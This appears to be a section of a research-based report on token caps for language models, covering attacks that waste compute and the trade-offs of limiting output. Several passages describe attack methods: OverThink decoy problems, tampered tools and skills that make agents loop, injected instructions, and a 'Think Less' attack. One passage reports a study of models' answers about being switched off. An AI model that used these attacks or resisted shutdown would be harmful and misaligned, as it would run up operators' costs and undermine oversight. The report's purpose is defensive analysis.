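Dong and colleagues also attacked a server they had rented. When one user in ten, or five in 100, was an attacker, the others waited much longer, mainly because their requests sat in a queue. A cap limits how much work attackers can add. Suppose 95 users need 300 tokens each and five attackers get 4,000 each. The server has to generate 48,500 tokens, 62% more than if all 100 users needed 300. A cap of 1,000 tokens would reduce the increase to 12%.

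### Needless reasoning

Reasoning models are vulnerable to a subtler attack, because users rarely see the reasoning. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed decoy problems in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or code repository. The model works through the decoy and then answers the user's real question as usual. The user may notice only a delay, while the company that runs the app pays for the extra reasoning.

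On questions about short Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens normally and 7,440 under attack, 46 times as many, and answered every question correctly in both cases. Across nine models and several kinds of question, the increase ranged from less than 1.5 times to 46 times. Attacks on coding agents increased reasoning by up to 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times in the open-source OpenCode, and the programs the agents wrote still passed all their tests.

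Newer models were not more resistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated about 1,700 reasoning tokens under attack, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated about 3,900.

A typical cap for a reasoning model would not have stopped any of these attacks. The strongest version of the attack on GPT-5 averaged about 15,500 reasoning tokens, well below the 25,000 that OpenAI recommends reserving. A cap of 2,000 tokens would stop most of the waste, but the model would also return nothing for many hard, legitimate questions.

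Models can also reason needlessly without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models kept repeating themselves when a question lacked a fact they needed, instead of declining to answer.

### Agents that keep going

If the cap on each response is *M* tokens, an attack on a single response can waste at most *M*. An agent produces many responses in one task, so an attack that lasts *n* responses can waste up to *nM*.

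*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through tools, the outside programs that an agent calls while it works. The tools were altered so that the agent had to make several long calls before it got the real result. Each response was capped at 16,384 tokens, but over six calls the agent could generate about 98,000 tokens in its calls. The six models tested averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query, compared with 87 to 1,298 normally. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large. A normal job running on the same machine slowed to about half its usual speed.

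The agents still completed most of their tasks. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 succeeded 96.2% of the time under attack, compared with 98.1% normally, so checking the final answer would not have revealed the attack. The researchers ran these tests in a simulator, and commercial agents might respond differently.

In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) attacked coding agents through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They rewrote 50 skills to require needless checks, retries and reports. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to sort the entries in a meditation log into four categories. The original skill cost $0.21 to run and the rewritten one cost $5.41.

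Across four combinations of agent and model, the most effective rewrite for each task multiplied token use by 5.4 to 10.1 on average. These averages somewhat overstate the attack's typical effect, because Zheng and Chen kept the best of about 20 attempts per task. With GPT-5.5, token use rose sixfold on average, but the cost of the whole set of tasks rose only 3.5-fold, from $133 to $464, presumably because token use grew by the largest factors on the cheapest tasks. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence about such attacks on agents in real use.

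### The worst-case bill

The most that *N* requests can cost is:

*N* × (*I* × *p*ᵢ + *M* × *p*ₒ)

Here *I* is the largest input allowed, *M* is the output cap, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are the prices of an input and an output token. Zheng and Chen put GPT-5.5's prices at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Kumar and colleagues give output prices of $50 per million for Claude Fable 5 and $270 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At those prices, the output from one request can cost at most:

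| Output cap, in tokens | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 25,000 | 75 cents | $1.25 | $6.75 |
| 100,000 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $27.00 |

None of these figures limits the total, because *N* can keep growing. Suppose an app lets each user send 20 requests a minute to GPT-5.5 with a cap of 25,000 tokens. One attacker could run up $21,600 in output charges in a day. Lowering the cap to 500 tokens would reduce this to $432, while keeping the high cap but adding a quota of 150,000 output tokens a minute would reduce it to $6,480. An attacker with ten accounts could multiply any of these charges by ten.

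For agents, the input can cost more than the output. Suppose an agent writes 20 responses of 10,000 tokens each, and the software resends all the earlier responses every time. The output comes to 200,000 tokens, or $6. The resent responses add up to 1.9 million tokens of input, or $9.50, not counting the original prompt, the tool results or any discount for repeated input.

An output cap may limit only a small part of what a run costs, as the meditation task shows. The run used about 1,014,000 tokens and cost $5.41. At Zheng and Chen's prices, only about 14,000 of those tokens can have been output. The agent ran 28 commands and edited files ten times, so if each step was a separate response, the average response was about 360 tokens. A cap of 500 tokens per response might hardly have affected the run.

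A budget for the whole run would work better, provided it counts the history each time the software resends it, which Anthropic's advisory task budget does not do. A spending cap like the one Avilla describes avoids the problem because it counts money, which this attacker is trying to waste.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of serious software security risks, gives guidance on this problem in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. According to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*, the dangers include denial of service, where a flood of work makes a system unavailable, and "denial of wallet", where the work runs up the owner's bill.

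OWASP recommends several kinds of limit:

- a reasonable maximum size for inputs
- rate limits and quotas on how many requests each source can make in a given period
- active management of computing resources, so that no single user or request takes too much
- timeouts and throttling for operations that need a lot of resources

A size limit on inputs does not stop 32-token prompts like those of Dong and colleagues, but it helps when a tool returns an enormous result that the agent must reread at every step. A timeout works much like an output cap measured in seconds.

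Rate limits are essential for limiting total output, but if they count only requests, they don't limit the length of each one. Dong and colleagues point out that several services offering open models count only requests, which gives an attacker a reason to make each request as long as possible. A provider needs to limit both the number of requests and the tokens in each, or limit total tokens directly.

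Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* also recommends two measures aimed more at agents: blocking recursive or runaway agents and requiring a person to approve expensive actions.

### What happens when a cap cuts the attack off

Zhou and colleagues tried limiting the tokens in each session and the number of tool calls. These limits held down the worst-case cost, but the attack still worked on most models because it adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible.

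Zheng and Chen ran the most direct test of an output cap. They stopped each attacked run once its total output reached twice what the same task normally needed:

| Agent and model | Token use under attack, no cap | Token use under attack, with cap | Tasks completed, no cap | Tasks completed, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3 times normal | 1.4 times | 80% | 62% |
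| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4 times | 1.2 times | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1 times | 1.4 times | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0 times | 1.3 times | 88% | 64% |

The cap prevented 93% to 96% of the extra tokens, but agents completed 23% to 48% fewer tasks. That gives a selectivity of 2 to about 4. Selectivity is low partly because the attack mixes waste with useful work in the same run, so the cap can't remove the waste without risking the useful work.

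Whether this is a good trade depends on what the operator stands to lose. Someone who pays $5.41 for a 21-cent task loses very little if the result is correct, and might prefer that to a cheap failure. A company with a million such tasks would probably prefer the failures, at least until it found the faulty skill. Either outcome would suit an attacker who wants to disrupt the work.

The test also favored the cap, because Zheng and Chen knew how much output each task normally needed, which most operators don't. If an agent's legitimate tasks range from 1,000 to 100,000 output tokens, a single cap that allows all of them also lets an attack multiply the output of the smallest task by 100.

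### Detecting waste instead of counting tokens

A better defence would stop wasteful work without cutting off long, useful work. Ordinary safety filters don't help, because the hostile text contains nothing forbidden. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source filters, and none flagged their decoys. Zhou and colleagues had safety models read entire runs, and the models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

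The simplest alternative is to detect repetition. Software can compare each new passage or tool call with the previous ones and stop the run after several close matches. This should catch an agent that keeps retrying a faulty test, and it would require little computation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites systems designed to detect or limit attacks that make a model run on, including *Breaking the Loop* and PD3F.

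But agents working normally also repeat themselves, for example when they check every minute whether a long job has finished. And a careful attacker can avoid exact repetition. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, each call looked like the next step of a single procedure. The agent with the meditation log was also doing real work, such as writing and revising files, although nobody needed it.

Looking for unusual text or length has similar problems. Dong and colleagues found that a filter for improbable text would block too many honest prompts. They expect monitoring output lengths to raise false alarms as well, and attackers could adapt to avoid it.

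Another approach is to paraphrase or filter the text before the reasoning model reads it. Kumar and colleagues had a model paraphrase the text, which cut reasoning from about 3,700 tokens to 250 with a generic decoy. With a decoy written to fit its surroundings, the reasoning model still used 820 tokens, compared with 540 without an attack. Accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Asking a model to remove irrelevant passages worked worse. With generic decoys, reasoning stayed high and accuracy fell to zero.

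They also propose two defences that they did not test. A second model could monitor the reasoning for signs of work on an unrelated problem. Or the software could set a limit on reasoning based only on the user's question, before the model sees any outside material. This is still a cap, but a much better one, because a question about a date would get a small allowance whatever the web page contained, and a hard mathematical problem would get a large one.

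For agents, progress is probably the most useful thing to check. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a task into subtasks and gives each a one-time token budget. Before sending a request, the controlling software calculates the most tokens the request could use, counting both input and output, and reserves that many. The agent can move on only after the software independently confirms that the subtask is complete.

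Retries are difficult to limit because allowing them without limit lets an attacker keep triggering errors, while stopping at the first error means an ordinary network fault can ruin an hour's work. Chen and colleagues draw retries from a separate pool that covers the whole task and never refills. They report that the system limited token use under attack while preserving performance on harmless tasks.

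The design assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the controlling software, and that this software can tell when a subtask is finished. The second assumption is realistic for a shop's refund agent, since the software can look up the order in the shop's records. It is much less realistic for an agent writing a research report, because no database records whether another hour of reading would improve the report.

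## What do caps cost in useful work, and can they make a model less safe?

A cap interferes little with useful work when answers are short, but a lot when a model has to write a long program or reason before it answers. It can also make a model less safe by cutting off a warning, stopping an agent partway through a change, or leading developers to turn down the reasoning that helps a model resist attack.

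### Unfinished work

A program that a cap cuts in half usually won't run, though half an essay may still be worth reading. Structured data is even more fragile. Suppose a shop asks a model to put 50 customer records into JSON, a format in which every opening bracket needs a closing one, and each record takes 40 tokens. A cap of 1,800 tokens cuts only the last 10% of the text and leaves 45 complete records, but the final bracket is missing, so ordinary software rejects the whole file.

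The shop will notice if the file is rejected, but if its software automatically adds the missing bracket, the shop will treat the 45 records as the full list. The same mistake with a list of a patient's allergies could be dangerous. Developers can avoid this mistake by checking for the label that providers attach to truncated replies. OpenAI also suggests telling the model to request more room if it can't answer within the limit, though this works only if the model detects the problem before it is cut off.

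Providers have raised their own limits because of such problems. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that OpenAI was testing a version of GPT-4o with a maximum answer of 64,000 tokens instead of 4,000, because customers wanted longer output. Code editing was one use that could benefit. At ten tokens per line, the old limit would have cut off any file longer than 400 lines.

### Reasoning that leaves no room for an answer

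Reasoning models can fail under caps that seem large enough for the visible answer. OpenAI's help page gives an example in which o3-mini, a reasoning model, has to write five one-line options with a cap of 100 tokens. Five short lines might fit, but the model could easily use all 100 tokens on reasoning before it writes them.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the loss by giving Qwen models the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 of harder competition problems. The cap applied to reasoning and answer together:

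| Model and test | Cap, in tokens | Correct with reasoning | Correct without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 512 | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 512 | 18.4% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM8K | 4,096 | 87.5% | 98.0% |

These figures probably overstate the reasoning models' performance, because when the cap cut an answer off, the researchers searched the unfinished reasoning for a number and gave credit if it was right.

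Nie and colleagues split the accuracy at a given cap into two parts:

accuracy = *F* × *a*₁ + (1 − *F*) × *a*₂

Here *F* is the share of answers the model finishes within the cap, *a*₁ is its accuracy on those, and *a*₂ is its accuracy on the rest. With a 512-token cap, Qwen3-8B could do the arithmetic but usually ran out of tokens. It finished 37.4% of its answers and got 99.0% of those right, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%.

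Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more because they reason at greater length, but the change of model generation may explain more than size does. The 8B model belongs to an older generation than the 27B one, and a 9B model from the newer generation scored 15.5% at 512 tokens, slightly worse than the 27B model. Whether the cause is size or generation, a provider that upgrades its model and keeps the old cap may lose far more useful work than before.

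Harder questions need more tokens. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, report that five large models all scored zero on AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, once the cap fell below about 4,000 tokens. One of them still solved 48.6% of the easier MATH-500 with about 1,000 tokens. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a cap of 1,024 tokens lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72.2% to 53.5%. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a cap of 4,096 tokens cut off the reasoning model Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of a set of advanced science questions, but cut off LLaMA-3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, on 0.5%.

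Even a very high cap can run out before a model produces an answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, allowed seven small open models 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, for each programming task. On several combinations of model and test, more than half of the attempts used all the tokens on reasoning and produced no code. In 94% of the attempts that ended this way, the model was repeating itself in a loop, so a tighter cap would have saved money and lost almost nothing.

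But 99% of the attempts that gave an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning contained no loop. A cap of 16,000 tokens would have cut these attempts short, and some of the lost reasoning was presumably useful.

Larger commercial models vary widely in how well they work under a cap. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used on mathematics problems. With 30% of their usual tokens, Grok 4.1 still solved 80% to 90% of the AIME problems, while GPT-5.1 solved 10% to 27%, depending on the form of reasoning. With 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% when it reasoned normally and 53% when it had to answer directly.

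Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model. A simpler explanation is that many capped answers never reached a result, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The scores also appear to come from only 30 problems, in which case 17% would be five problems.

### Telling the model its budget

A model that is told its limit could in principle plan its output to fit, but just stating the limit doesn't work very well. Twist and colleagues asked their models to use at most 8,000 tokens for reasoning. Only one model responded strongly, and it still exceeded the limit in 22% of attempts, down from 36%. Asking for brief reasoning without giving a number lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although the model had rarely run out of tokens without that instruction.

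A forced switch was more reliable. When the reasoning reached a set length, the software inserted the marker that ends it, and the model had to answer from its reasoning so far. At the best setting, this raised one coding model's accuracy by almost 20 points over unrestricted reasoning. For another model, it reduced the tokens used per correct answer from roughly 300,000 to 61,000. However, Twist and colleagues chose the best setting after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

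Other researchers train models to use information about their remaining budget. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts markers during generation that show what fraction of the budget remains, and training withholds the reward for length once an answer exceeds its budget by a quarter. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to agents. After each step, the agent sees how many tokens it has left and how many the last step used, and it must state how many it will use on the next one.

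In *BAGEN* (2026), an agent partway through a task has to estimate whether it can finish within the budget and, if so, how many more tokens it needs. Good estimates would help with safety as well as cost, because an agent could then decline to start a change it couldn't finish.

Training can also make reasoning shorter in general. Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to leave out reasoning of little value. Its average output on four mathematics tests fell from 6,252 tokens to 2,313, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from finishing more answers. Answers were capped at 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on AIME, so it must have hit the cap often.

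This is good for customers, but it weakens a fixed cap meant to prevent harm, just as greater efficiency weakens an agent's token budget.

### An example with overlapping lengths

The amount of useful work a cap prevents for each harmful answer it stops depends on how much useful and harmful answers overlap in length. Suppose useful answers have a median length of 400 tokens, harmful ones have a median of 1,200, and the natural logarithm of length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. About two-thirds of the useful answers are then between 150 and 1,100 tokens long, and about two-thirds of the harmful ones are between 440 and 3,300.

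A cap of *c* tokens cuts off a share 1 − Φ(ln(*c*/*m*)) of answers, where *m* is the median answer length and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. By this formula, a cap of 1,000 tokens cuts off 18% of useful answers and 57% of harmful ones, a selectivity of 3.2.

Now suppose that four out of five harmful users ask for the rest when the cap cuts them off, and that honest users don't:

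| Cap, in tokens | Useful answers stopped | Harmful answers stopped, no splitting | Selectivity | Harmful answers stopped, with splitting | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 41% | 81% | 2.0 | 16% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 57% | 3.2 | 11% | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 5.4% | 30% | 5.7 | 6.1% | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 11% | 10.7 | 2.3% | 2.1 |

With splitting, the two tighter caps do worse than deleting answers at random. The looser caps are still somewhat selective, but the 4,000-token cap stops only about one harmful answer in 44.

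If a share *s* of harmful users split their requests, the selectivity is multiplied by 1 − *s*. It falls to 1 when *s* = 1 − 1/*S*, where *S* is the original selectivity. For the 1,000-token cap, that happens when 69% of harmful users split their requests.

Honest users may not ask for the rest of a cut-off answer because the app has no button for it, or because a program processes the answer overnight with nobody watching. Someone collecting a long harmful text has good reason to check that it's complete. If honest users asked for the rest just as often, the selectivity would return to its original value, but the cap would stop much less text, harmful or legitimate, and would mainly cause delay.

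### Missing warnings and half-finished changes

A cap that truncates an answer removes any warning at the end. For example, an answer about a medicine might give the dose first and then list the people who shouldn't take it. If the cap cuts off the list, the user sees only the dose and could be worse informed than if the model had refused to answer. The developer can instruct the model to put warnings first. The developer can also withhold truncated answers, but then the user loses the useful part too.

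A cap can also interfere with safety training. Qi and colleagues trained a model to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening, and a cap could end the answer before the switch. The reader would then miss the refusal but also get less of any harmful text before it, so the cap could make the answer either safer or more harmful.

Agents carry a greater risk because they change things as they go. Suppose an agent is replacing the 200 rules that control access to a company's network. It deletes the old rules with one short command, then writes the new ones at 100 tokens each. If it has only 12,000 tokens left after the deletion, it will write 120 rules and stop, leaving 80 missing. Depending on the system, this may lock staff out or let strangers in.

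Pausing the agent is better than ending the run, because someone can then add tokens. But if it pauses on Friday night, the network may be left with only some of its rules changed until Monday. It is safer to write all the new rules first and have the software replace the old set in a single operation, so that an interruption leaves the old set in place. An advisory budget like Anthropic's also reduces the risk, because the model can exceed it to finish what it is doing.

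An agent that can see its token budget and is told to stay strictly within it might save tokens by cutting padding or by skipping checks. It would be sensible to reserve part of the budget for checking and undoing work.

### Does less reasoning make a model easier to attack?

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's early reasoning models usually resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. In one test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its rules on subjects such as self-harm and extremism, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

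The three middle levels each took about 16 attempts on average. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so this test alone doesn't establish a smooth trend. But when the researchers took prompts that had worked at one level and tried them at the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

The benefit of longer reasoning was clearer for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf. When Zaremba and colleagues planted such instructions in web pages, longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* One, QwQ-32B, ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000.

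The danger comes from the methods developers use to get answers under a tight cap, such as switching reasoning off or forcing an early answer. A simple cap doesn't necessarily cause this weakness, because a model cut off in the middle of its reasoning gives no answer, so the attack usually fails along with the task. Wu and colleagues set the reasoning length by forcing the model to start its answer, so their result at 100 tokens is fairly direct evidence of the risk.

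Attackers can exploit the weakness too. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "Think Less" attack, which tries to make the model reason less so that a second attack succeeds. If the developer has already turned reasoning down, the attacker can skip this first step.

Longer reasoning doesn't help in every case, and several conditions seem to matter.

A cap on reasoning probably weakens a model's protection against hijacking by injected instructions more than it weakens refusals of harmful requests. A model can check an injected instruction against a simple rule, such as following only the user, but requests for dangerous information are more ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that longer reasoning helped when the attacker could rephrase such a request to hide its purpose. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning length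 from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Reasoning did help o1 models resist a collection of 35 known jailbreaks, so it can still protect against some misuse.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept images, using pictures that an attacker had altered to mislead them. Extra reasoning and explicit safety instructions helped models that already had some resistance from training, but did little for those that had none. More reasoning may not help a model that misreads the picture.

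Wu and colleagues also checked whether forbidden material appeared anywhere in the hidden reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, longer reasoning made models less safe. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

The chance of a leak grows with each token, just as the chance of success grows with each attempt in repeated sampling. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. This matters a lot when the secret is a password, since a single appearance reveals it, but less for prompt injection, where a model may quote a hidden instruction in its reasoning and then ignore it.

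Hiding the reasoning prevents most such leaks, but it is a weaker defence for agents that call tools while they reason, because a harmful call takes effect even if the reasoning is hidden.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer.

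Gema and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of responses that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. The questions didn't test whether the models would act to avoid being switched off, and answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. These results are a reason to test a model at several reasoning lengths, but they are only weak support for a cap.

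### Why short texts are harder to trace

Short texts are harder to identify as machine-written because they contain less evidence. A statistical watermark is one way to mark a model's text. Before each token, the software uses the preceding text and a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves, one labelled green, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green token. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about half of ordinary text and more of watermarked text.

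If a text of *T* tokens contains *g* green ones, the detector's score is:

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

For a fixed share of green tokens, the score grows with the square root of the length. Suppose 70% of the tokens in watermarked text are green, and the detector reports a match only when *z* is at least 4, so that it wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000. If each token is independent, its accuracy on watermarked text works out as follows:

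| Length, in tokens | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 200 | 96% |

This detector could therefore have traced almost no outputs under OpenAI's old 30-token limit. In practice, detection also depends on the text. The watermark is weaker in dates and standard phrases because the model has little choice in how to write them, and paraphrasing can remove it.

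The loss is smaller if an investigator can collect many posts from the same account. Ten posts of 30 tokens give 300 tokens of evidence, enough for this detector to catch more than 99% of such accounts. But a propagandist who uses each account once leaves only one short post to examine.

### Do shorter answers contain fewer errors?

A shorter answer usually contains fewer factual errors because it makes fewer claims. If a model makes 40 claims and gets 10% of them wrong, the full answer has four errors. Cutting the answer in half leaves two, if the errors are spread evenly, but a reader who relies on any one claim is just as likely to be misled.

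A cap lowers the error rate per claim only if the later claims are less reliable than the earlier ones. That is plausible for a biography of an obscure person, where a model may begin with well-known facts and start guessing when it runs out. If 5% of the first 20 claims and 15% of the next 20 were wrong, a cap after the first 20 would halve the error rate, from 10% to 5%. In a mathematical argument, the errors may come early and the corrections late, so a cap could raise the error rate.

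A developer who shortens answers by asking the model to make fewer claims would probably reduce errors, but asking it to fit the same number of claims into fewer words might not reduce them at all.

Limiting how much a model reasons before it answers seems to do little harm on some questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning did not reliably make models more accurate on questions that depend on factual knowledge. If a model never learned someone's date of birth, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning are unlikely to supply it. A customer who mostly asks for such facts can accept a much lower limit on reasoning than one who asks for programs or proofs.
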